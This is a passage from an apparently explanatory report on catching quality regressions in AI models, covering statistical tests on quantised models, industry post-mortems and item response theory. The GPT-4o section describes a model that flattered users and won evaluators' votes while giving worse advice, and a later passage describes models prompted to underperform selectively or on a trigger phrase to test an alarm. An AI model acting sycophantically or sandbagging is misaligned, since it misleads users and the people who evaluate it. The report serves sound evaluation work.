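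Between 1.3% and 2.8% of tasks flipped anyway. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That small difference can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. In reruns of the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were on the mathematics suite. None of the three tests flagged any of the four changes.

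They then tested changes that could harm the model, mostly *quantisation*, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. The table gives a selection.

| Model and change | Change in score (points) | Tasks that flipped | New failures | New passes | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, older processors | +0.14 | 2.7% | 327 | 363 | 0.92 |
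| Llama 8B, 8-bit version (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit working memory | −0.79 | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | 1,816 | 1,378 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit working memory | −0.29 | 4.2% | 453 | 395 | 0.025 |
| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.6% | 1,454 | 1,235 | 0.00001 |

The 4-bit version of Llama 70B lost 39 points, far more than quantisation should cause. A spot check of the same model in different serving software showed a much smaller loss, so the authors suspect a bug in the first program. The drop is large enough to notice without a statistical test, but it's a good example of a serving fault that a suite can easily detect.

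*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) argued that accuracy hides how much a compressed model has changed, because new passes and new failures nearly cancel out. It proposed counting flips, the total of both, instead. Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur when nothing important has changed. The two 8-bit changes to Llama 8B in the table support them, since both flipped about 9% of tasks but only one lowered the score significantly.

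McNemar's test measures the net effect of an update, so it will miss a decline in refunds if cancellations improve equally. That improvement doesn't help customers whose refund requests used to succeed and now fail. The number of cases that flip between passing and failing is a reasonable warning that something has changed, provided the team knows how many flips to expect from an ordinary rerun.

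The abstract's claim that the 0.3-point drop on Llama 70B can be "confidently" attributed to real degradation is too strong. The pooled p-value was 0.025 and the max drop p-value was 0.046, but Fisher's method gave 0.076. None of these would be significant at 5% under a strict correction for using three tests. The evidence for the other declines in the table is much stronger.

These results come from models that scored between 42% and 57%, so each model passed thousands of tasks and failed thousands. A company whose assistant passes 98% of 500 tasks can use the same test, but far fewer tasks will flip between pass and fail.

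### Small suites with almost no failures

If the old version passed all 200 tasks in a suite, the new version can't produce any new passes, so every changed result is a new failure. With four new failures, the p-value is (1/2)⁴, or 0.063. With five it is (1/2)⁵, or 0.031, which is below the usual 5% threshold. The smallest significant drop is therefore five tasks, or 2.5 percentage points. If the old version had failed one task that the new version passes, five new failures would give a p-value of 0.109, and the team would need seven to get below the threshold.

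The suite is poor at detecting a drop of that size. If the new version's true failure rate is 2.5%, it will fail at least five of the 200 tasks in only about 56% of runs. For an 80% chance of detection, the true failure rate has to be about 3.3%. If the tasks are representative, a product with a million conversations a day would then have 33,000 failures a day.

The team also needs to choose its baseline run carefully. An assistant that fails 1% of trials will fail two tasks out of 200 on average, and will only occasionally score 100%. If the team uses a perfect run as the baseline, an identical assistant will usually look worse.

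Repeated trials can still give strong evidence that a single task has regressed. Suppose the old version passed a refund task in all ten trials, and the new version fails it in all ten. If the two versions were equally good at that task, the chance of this split would be about one in 185,000. The team has found a regression, even though the overall score has fallen by only half a point. Checking every task this way increases the number of false alarms, however. In the McNemar test, the ten trials still count as one task. Kübler and colleagues point out that a team that treats reruns as new tasks can make any small difference look significant by rerunning the suite often enough.

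Another approach is to average the trials for each task and compare the two versions with a permutation test. The test randomly swaps their scores on each task, thousands of times, and counts how often the difference between the averages is at least as large as the real one. It also works for graders that award partial marks, which can preserve information that a pass mark discards. On a question-answering suite with scores from 0 to 100%, an 8-bit version of Llama 8B averaged 58.2%, compared with 59.2% for the original. The p-value was 0.0014 with the full scores, but 0.047 when they were converted into passes and failures. A support suite that records only whether the assistant resolved the problem could similarly miss a decline in how clearly the assistant explains itself.

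### Dropping tasks that never flip

McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the two versions disagree, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks whose results are unlikely to flip. They tried this on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They ran Llama 8B on every question ten times, with enough randomness in its answers to flip about 20% of the results each time. They then removed the 5,604 questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and checked what they would have missed in two of their quantisation experiments.

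| Change to Llama 8B | Flips on all 12,032 questions | Flips on the shortened set | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 | 2,116 | 86% |
| 8-bit working memory | 1,864 | 1,662 | 89% |

The paper gives the size of the shortened set as 6,807, although subtracting 5,604 from 12,032 leaves 6,428. Either way, the shortened set omits nearly half the questions and keeps most of the flips. If the lost flips had the same balance of failures and passes as those kept, the signal-to-noise ratio for the 4-bit version would fall by about 7%. Removing the same number of questions at random would lower it by about a quarter.

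This trade-off suits a team that wants to detect small, widespread declines, and it could be even more favorable in a saturated suite. If the assistant always passes 480 of its 500 tasks and passes each of the other 20 half the time, its average score is 98%, but in the Rasch model those 20 tasks provide practically all the information about a slight loss of ability. The team could run each of them 25 times in the same 500 task runs that the full suite requires.

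But the shortened suite would be bad at detecting a large fault confined to one area. Suppose 40 of the 480 reliable tasks involve refunds, and only two of the uncertain ones do. If an engineer then breaks the refund tool, at least 40 reliable tasks in the full suite fail at once, which is too many to attribute to chance. In the shortened suite, the fault affects at most two tasks, which the assistant already failed half the time.

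The ten noisy runs could not have predicted such a fault, because they only reveal tasks on which the assistant is already unsure. Even in the MMLU-Pro experiment, where the changes were mild, the 4-bit version flipped 356 questions that had been removed as unlikely to flip. The paper's recommendation suits its purpose of comparing many compressed versions of the same model with little compute. A company that also changes its prompts and tools still needs the tasks its assistant always passes, spread across everything the assistant does.

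## Regressions in ChatGPT and Claude that evaluations missed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published post-mortems of three episodes in which an assistant got worse and the company's tests failed to prevent it. The post-mortems describe what the tests showed, who reported the problem and what turned out to be wrong. They can't show how often tests miss a regression, because companies rarely write publicly about the regressions their tests caught and can't write about those nobody noticed.

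### A flattering update to ChatGPT, April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of good advice. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

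The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the scoring used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main component of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

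Before the release, OpenAI had run offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, with generally good results. It had also run safety tests, but those that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, people who tried the new version seemed to like it. The only warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

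The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the update had trained the model to win. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of their human evaluators "to look preferable, rather than actually improving the responses". A model like that will do well in any comparison that counts votes, so a larger A/B test would only have made the misleading result more precise. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

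OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned an earlier trial with volunteers for some updates. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it had expected the effects to be subtle.

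### Three faults in the servers behind Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's models got worse for some users in the summer of 2025 because of faults in the systems that run them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in time.

From August 5, Anthropic mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed requests increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Their next messages tended to go there too, so some users were affected much more than average.

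On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use Google's processors. It occasionally made Claude assign a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. Anthropic removed the setting on September 2.

The remaining fault came from new code for choosing the next word. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the serving software then picks one of the more likely ones. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely words. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into processor instructions, sometimes made this method drop the most likely word. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally masked the bug, and engineers removed it in August because they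 believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work perfectly in one request and fail in the next. The fault could also appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small group of users. These missed the decline that users were reporting. Complaints began in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not start investigating until late in the month. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by then developers were sharing examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected Anthropic of secretly limiting the models. On September 9, Anthropic reported two faults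 in a status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped find them. User reports also helped the company discover that the compiler fault had affected an older model, Opus 3, and it corrected this on September 12.

Anthropic says the tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a programming task takes twenty steps, and Claude makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs 95% of its mistakes. It will pass about 99% of such tasks. If a server fault doubles the rate of mistakes, it will still pass 98%. But the share of tasks with at least one mistake will rise from 18% to 33%, and users will have to wait while Claude repairs the mistakes. In a suite of 500 tasks, a grader that checks only the finished program would record about five more failures, while one that checks every step would find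 mistakes in about 75 more tasks.

Anthropic thought a more fundamental problem was that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately think of that day's change to how requests were distributed. Privacy rules made the faults harder to reproduce because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported.

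Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that serve its customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests. A *unit test* checks one small piece of software on its own, for example whether the most likely word always survives the selection step. Hearn objected that Anthropic planned simply to rely more on evaluations.

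Hearn has a point. Engineers can verify that a request reached the right kind of server without querying Claude, and a program can search answers for stray Thai characters far more easily than a suite of coding tasks can reveal their effects. The compiler bug would have been harder to catch this way because it appeared only with certain combinations of configuration and number of requests processed together, and a unit test would have had to include one of them.

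### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next spring, users complained about problems in Claude Code, although Anthropic's servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting from high to medium, so Claude reasoned less before answering. It did this because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

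On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, where the model can use it to see why it made each edit. The change was meant to delete the older reasoning once, when the session resumed, but it deleted reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

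The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version meant for customers. They took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the related code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when using the newer model Opus 4.7, but not when using Opus 4.6.

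The last of the three changes, the April 16 prompt line against verbosity, limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression on the evaluations in use. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the line.

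That figure is less informative than it looks because Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the evaluation contained, how many other evaluations showed no drop, or whether 3% means percentage points. A team that tests many prompt lines on many suites will see some drops of this size by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, but Anthropic reports no significance test.

Users again noticed the decline first. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions that found performance had fallen below an earlier baseline. The audit is useful evidence from outside the company, but it did not use a fixed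 test suite, so the results would also have got worse if the work had become harder over the same weeks.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as its customers. For changes that might make Claude less capable, it also promised a longer trial period, more evaluations, and then a gradual release.

### Why the tests missed them

Neither company names saturation as the sole cause of any of these failures, and the three post-mortems don't mention it. They also omit the scores of the suites that missed the faults, so saturation can't be ruled out. The last column of this table is therefore an inference from what the companies say about each fault.

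| Regression | Why testing did not prevent it | Would harder tasks have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic | No release test covered the behaviour | No |
| Claude requests reach the wrong servers | The fault affected few requests at first; evaluations were noisy and did not run continuously on the live system | Only on the affected servers |
| Claude picks wrong words or characters | Claude recovered from many mistakes; evaluations were noisy | Perhaps, but direct checks would be cheaper |
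| Claude Code reasons less | Anthropic measured a small loss and accepted it | Perhaps, by showing a larger loss |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | The bug needed an hour's break to appear, and other experiments hid it | No |
| Claude Code limits the length of its text | The first evaluations were too narrow, too easy or too small | Possibly |

*Missing coverage* is the clearest cause. OpenAI would have learned nothing about flattery from much harder mathematics problems. Similarly, a very difficult programming task would not have revealed the lost reasoning in Claude Code unless the test included a break of more than an hour. Anthropic calls such breaks a corner case, but for Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, they are a normal part of using the product. Developers who choose test tasks by their own idea of normal use can easily leave out something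 that many customers do every day.

A team that writes the missing test still has to make it hard enough to detect the problem. A model that praises every business plan may still refuse to agree that the earth is flat. If a sycophancy test contains only claims that absurd, the model will get a perfect score even though it still flatters users.

The server faults of 2025 come closer to a ceiling effect, because Claude could make more mistakes and still finish its tasks. Such *forgiving tasks* can hide a decline even when the suite's score is far from 100%. Suppose Claude finds 60% of a suite's tasks easy and the other 40% impossible. It scores 60%, and a few more mistakes won't change that score. Anthropic's explanation therefore supports the claim that easy tasks hide regressions, but it doesn't show that the company's scores were near their maximum.

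Noise is enough to explain why evaluations missed the routing fault in its early weeks. If a suite of 500 tasks had gone through the affected system in mid-August, about four would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all four, the team could easily have attributed the result to chance.

User reports are noisy too, and a company that investigates them may still miss the fault. After complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on October 31 that the Codex team had found several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large problem. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a developer's account with a deliberately similar title, documents a regression that the investigation missed, though it had been in the product since October 1. The developer reported the cause, with benchmarks, on January 8,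 2026.

Tests can also miss a fault because they run on a different system from the one customers use. Anthropic had this problem in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it responded by promising continuous tests on its live servers, but those would not necessarily have covered the part of Claude Code that handled old reasoning in 2026. The problem also affects companies that rent a model. When the routing fault was at its worst on Anthropic's own service, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of Sonnet 4 requests on Google's cloud platform. A company that tested its support assistant through Google but served its customers through Anthropic would have seen almost nothing wrong in its tests.

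Anthropic's tests detected the loss from reducing Claude's reasoning, but the company accepted it in exchange for shorter waits. Users disagreed with that trade-off, which is enough to explain the reversal. Still, a ceiling effect may have made the loss look smaller than it was for people with difficult work. By the Rasch formula, losing half a unit of ability lowers a 95% pass rate to 92%, but a 50% pass rate to 38%. If most of Anthropic's test tasks were easy for Claude, a "slightly" lower score could have meant many more failures on hard programming jobs. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to settle this.

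The length limit is the best candidate for a regression hidden by a ceiling, because several weeks of testing revealed nothing and another evaluation later showed a drop. However, Anthropic describes the later set as broader, which doesn't necessarily mean harder. It may have included tasks, missing from the first set, that Claude does worse when it has to be brief. Or the first set may have been too small to detect a three-point drop reliably. Scores on the first set from before and after the change would help distinguish these explanations. A ceiling would plausibly explain the missed drop if Claude had been passing 98% of those tasks, but missing coverage or noise would be more likely if it had been passing 60%, with many tasks passed only some of the time.

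## How to tell whether a test suite is saturated

Outsiders can't determine what hid the decline in Claude Code, but a company that suspects its own test suite is saturated has all the records it needs to check. The steps below start with stored results, and only step 3 requires running the suite on something new.

### Step 1: Plot the score over releases

The company plots the suite's score for each release with its 95% Wilson interval, which remains usable near 100%. For 490 passes out of 500, the interval runs from 96.4% to 98.9%. If a year of releases fits inside that band, the total score has not separated them. (The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues does a similar job for rival models.)

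A flat line on the chart can only suggest saturation, because the line also stays flat when the assistant hasn't changed. A jump can also mislead if the test software has changed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that scores rose significantly after the organisation upgraded the software it runs models in, in February 2026. Its default chart now leaves out the older results. A company should mark every change to its graders and test software on its own chart.

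### Step 2: List each task's pass history

Next, the company lists each task's result in every release and sorts the tasks into those the assistant always passed, never passed or sometimes passed. The last group is the most likely to reveal a small general decline.

Some tasks give the same result for almost any system. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave 20,986 benchmark questions to 114 models, ranging from very small ones to the strongest available. They dropped 1,685 questions (8%) because every ordinary language model in the group gave the same answer, usually the right one. Successive versions of one assistant are much more alike than those models, so a far larger share of a company's test questions is likely to give the same result for every version.

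Passing every trial of a task is weak evidence that an assistant does it reliably. Twelve passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, and the grader may accept anything. A task that never passes is also suspect. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is usually broken. It recommends keeping a reference solution for every task, which is an output known to pass all its graders.

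### Step 3: Run a version known to be worse

The company then runs the suite on a deliberately degraded assistant, such as an older, smaller or compressed model, or the current model with a key instruction missing from its prompt. It counts the new failures and new passes and uses McNemar's test to calculate a p-value from them. If the score doesn't clearly fall, the suite is unlikely to catch a real regression of that size and kind.

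Programmers check their tests in a similar way, called *mutation testing*. A tool makes many copies of a program ("mutants") and plants one small fault in each. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the tests have "killed" it. If they all pass, the mutant survives, and the programmer knows that a test is missing or too weak. Suppose the program allows refunds of up to $100, but one mutant allows only refunds below $100. Only a test with a refund of exactly $100 would kill that mutant. The share of mutants killed measures how well the tests detect faults rather than the quality of the program.

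Some mutants survive because the planted change doesn't affect what the program does. The same can happen with an assistant, as it did with the 8-bit version of Llama 8B that Kübler and colleagues tested. A company that planted this change would blame its suite for missing damage that wasn't there. The company therefore needs separate evidence that the degraded version is worse, for example from people who compare the answers both versions give to real customers. It also shouldn't count a mutant as killed because of a single failure that happened by chance.

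The planted fault can also be too large to be informative. The support assistant's launch version passed only 300 of the 500 conversations, so the suite can distinguish it from today's version. The suite might still miss a bad prompt edit. It is more useful to plant several faults of different sizes, for example by removing one instruction at a time.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested a more refined alarm on deliberately altered models. The researchers used system prompts to make models act with maximum caution, in some runs only on their weakest category of harmful requests or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The alarm flags improbable patterns of results, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, which can occur even when the total score looks normal. It caught at least 80% of these selective changes, at a setting that also flagged 10% of unaltered models.

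### Estimating difficulty and discrimination

Running several systems on the same suite produces a table of results by system and task. Statistical software can use this table to estimate how informative each task is. This invented example has one trial per cell.

| Task | Small model | Launch version | Current version | Larger model | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order | pass | pass | pass | pass | Too easy for all four |
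| Refund without an order number | fail | fail | pass | pass | Separates weak from strong |
| Explain the returns policy | pass | pass | fail | fail | Possibly a wrong answer key |

The usual model gives each task two numbers. Its *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which a system passes half the time. Its *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. For a system of ability θ, the chance is

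P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The Rasch formula is the special case in which every task has the same discrimination.

The software has to estimate the systems' abilities and each task's a and b together. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes one version, which starts with a rough guess. The software finds the abilities that best fit the results, then holds them fixed while it finds the best a and b for each task, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, the software also has to set these, for example by giving the systems an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

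A task's information about ability is a²·P(1 − P), where a is the task's discrimination and P is the probability of passing it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark it studied, so one task can be about a hundred times as informative as another with the same pass rate.

A team with a few versions of one assistant can't estimate discrimination well, because the versions have nearly the same ability and the team sees only one point on each task's curve. Suppose the assistant passes two tasks 95% of the time, one with a discrimination of 1 and the other with a discrimination of 3. The tasks look the same in today's results, but if the assistant loses half a unit of ability, its pass rate falls to 92% on the first and 81% on the second. Testing degraded versions helps because it shows other parts of each curve.

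Repeated trials of the same model reduce the noise in its results, but they can't replace testing more systems. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the task estimates fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of different systems, so halving the error takes four times as many systems. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional minimum of 200 test-takers for this kind of statistical model. In the paper's attempt with 15 language models, the calculation did not converge, and it gave ability estimates from −15.9 to 11.1, an implausible range on a scale where most values should lie between −3 and 3.

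Even with many models, estimates of how well an item discriminates can be misleading. The safety study split its models (up to 192) into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items according to one half, and re-estimated them on the other. On two benchmarks, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination. If an item happens to split the models perfectly, its estimate grows without limit, so a team that picks the items with the highest estimates is partly selecting for chance. The researchers raised the share kept to 68% and 76% by adding a *prior*, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a method for choosing grading criteria, uses a prior for the same reason. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulated conditions and found that the methods fast enough for large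 benchmarks can be unreliable when there are few models or their abilities are unusually distributed.

A company could enlarge its table with other developers' models, but the formula assumes that a stronger system is more likely to pass every task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can differ systematically in which tasks favour them. A task that separates two developers' models may not separate a good prompt from a bad one. With only five versions, a team will probably learn more by counting how often the current assistant passes each task in repeated trials and how much that rate falls in each degraded version.

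### Step 4: Break the average down

An average of 98% can hide a group of conversations with a much lower score. The company labels each task by language, topic and length, and calculates the score and interval for each group. It should also compare each group's share of the tasks with its share of real traffic.

The parts of one test can differ greatly in how well they separate systems. Takayama and Shimizu analysed each of the 57 subjects in the knowledge test MMLU separately. The average discrimination was 1.93 for questions on high school government and politics, and 0.16 for high school mathematics. Of the 270 mathematics questions, 121 had no measurable discrimination, because the mathematics was too hard for most of the models rather than too easy.

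A task that separates stronger models from weaker ones in one language may not do so when translated. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same mathematics problems in several languages and found an average correlation of only 0.10 between their discrimination in one language and in another. The paper concludes that discrimination depends on how a problem is worded in each language. That may be right, but noisy estimates of discrimination would also produce low correlations.

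The main risk in this step is making the groups too small. Splitting a suite of 500 tasks by five languages, ten topics and three lengths gives 150 groups of about three tasks each. Checking many groups also produces false alarms, so it's better to choose a few groups before looking at the results.

### Step 5: Read the remaining failures

A reviewer reads the full record of every failed trial and decides whether the assistant made a mistake or the test was flawed. This gives the *effective ceiling*, the highest score a correct assistant can get. If the graders reject correct work on 8 of 500 tasks, the effective ceiling is 98.4%, and an assistant at 98% can raise its score by only 0.4 percentage points.

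The ceiling can be much lower than that. CORE-Bench asks AI agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on its hardest version and later 95%. Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that replacing the benchmark's own agent software with Claude Code raised the score to 78% without changing the grading. The benchmark's team then accepted correct answers that the grader had rejected on eight tasks, and removed one task because its data was no longer online. By Anthropic's account, one grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

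So about two-thirds of the improvement came from the new software. But the faults mattered more than their share suggests, because nine faulty tasks out of 45 lowered the effective ceiling to about 80%. The score of 78% was almost perfect, though it seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. Nobody had noticed the faults when the best agents scored around 20%. Many appeared only when a stronger agent solved tasks by correct methods that the benchmark's makers hadn't expected, so a team has to repeat this step as its assistant improves.

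OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing faults in Python programs. It had created this 500-task version in 2024 by having three experts review every candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether models or tasks were holding it back. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

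- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The effective ceiling would be 83.6% if nobody could pass those 82 tasks, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the program's later release notes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem, which suggests that they had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because of the faulty tests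 and this leakage. The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, since the engineers examined only those that were difficult for o3.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In one, according to The Decoder, the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two. Yet the best score had already reached 80.3%, well above the 70% maximum if no broken task could be passed. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete repairs pass. A team can't find these tasks by reading failures, so it should also read a sample of the passes.

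Some of the last few failures on an old benchmark may be real model errors, though people often blame them all on faulty questions. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave several leading models the questions from fifteen benchmarks reputed to be saturated. They inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the bad ones. Bad questions had caused more than half of the failures on most of the benchmarks. But on most of the cleaned versions, no model of January 2025 scored 100%. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Errors in the original benchmarks had hidden this weakness. The cleaned versions may still contain bad questions, because the researchers didn't inspect questions where every model's answer matched the key.

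For a large suite, Land and Bikel offer a way to choose which tasks to read first. Their formula gives each task's curve a maximum chance of passing, and tests whether stronger models become less likely to give the official answer. Of the 200 questions it ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong answer keys, although a language model made most of those judgements. Looking for questions that the ten strongest models get wrong did almost as well, at 91.5%, and is much easier for a small team.

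### Step 6: Compare the suite with complaints and production measures

The company sorts recent complaints by cause and looks for tasks in the suite that resemble each group. If a group has no matching tasks, the suite doesn't cover that problem. If the assistant passes the matching tasks, they may be too easy or the graders too lenient. The company can also plot the suite's score beside a measure from the live product, such as the share of conversations that customers abandon.

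Complaints are an uneven sample. Anthropic notes that they are sparse, lean towards severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. Production measures cover everyone but don't include a correct answer to grade against. Both can change for reasons unrelated to the assistant's quality, such as a price rise or a new group of customers.

### A worked diagnosis of the support suite

Suppose the company with the 500 support conversations follows these steps and gets these results, which are invented. Its last twelve releases each passed between 487 and 492 conversations, and the latest passed 490. Across those twelve runs, 462 conversations always passed, 4 always failed and 34 had mixed results.

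The engineers then plant three faults. They have independent evidence about the smaller model from 200 replayed customer conversations, in which reviewers judged that it solved 150 problems, compared with 174 for the current version.

| Planted fault | New failures | New passes | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 12 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Refund tool switched off | 38 | 2 | below 0.000001 |
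| Memory of earlier conversations switched off | 3 | 3 | 0.66 |

The suite easily detects the broken refund tool. It doesn't clearly detect the smaller model, though that model's rate of solving customers' problems is 12 percentage points lower. It doesn't detect the loss of memory at all, because none of the 500 customers returns after a break.

Scoring short and long conversations separately shows where the smaller model does worse. The assistant passes 437 of the 440 short conversations and 53 of the 60 long ones. Its score on the long ones is 88%, with an interval from 78% to 94%. Ten of the smaller model's 12 new failures are in long conversations, so the short ones are almost useless for detecting this kind of decline.

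A support manager reads the ten failures and finds the four tasks that never pass are faulty. Two have graders that require an exact phrase, one relies on an old returns policy, and one requires a refund above the assistant's $100 limit. Three of the four are short conversations, so the assistant made no real mistakes in the short group. The effective ceiling is 496 out of 500, or 99.2%. The manager also reads 50 passes and finds two in which the assistant gave a wrong delivery date, an error no grader checks for.

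Long conversations with several requests account for 140 of 300 recent complaints (47%), but only 12% of the suite. Another 45 complaints come from returning customers. The share of customers the assistant hands over to a person has risen from 11% to 14% in four months, while the score has stayed flat. The company opened in a new country during those months, so the increase doesn't prove the assistant got worse.

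The short conversations are saturated as a measure of general ability, but the company should keep them because they detect faults like the broken refund tool. It should repair the four faulty tasks and add a check on delivery dates. It also needs more long conversations, because the 60 it has are hard enough to be informative but too few for a reliable result. Finally, it needs entirely new tasks for returning customers, which don't have to be difficult to reveal that the memory has stopped working.

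## Ways of building harder tests

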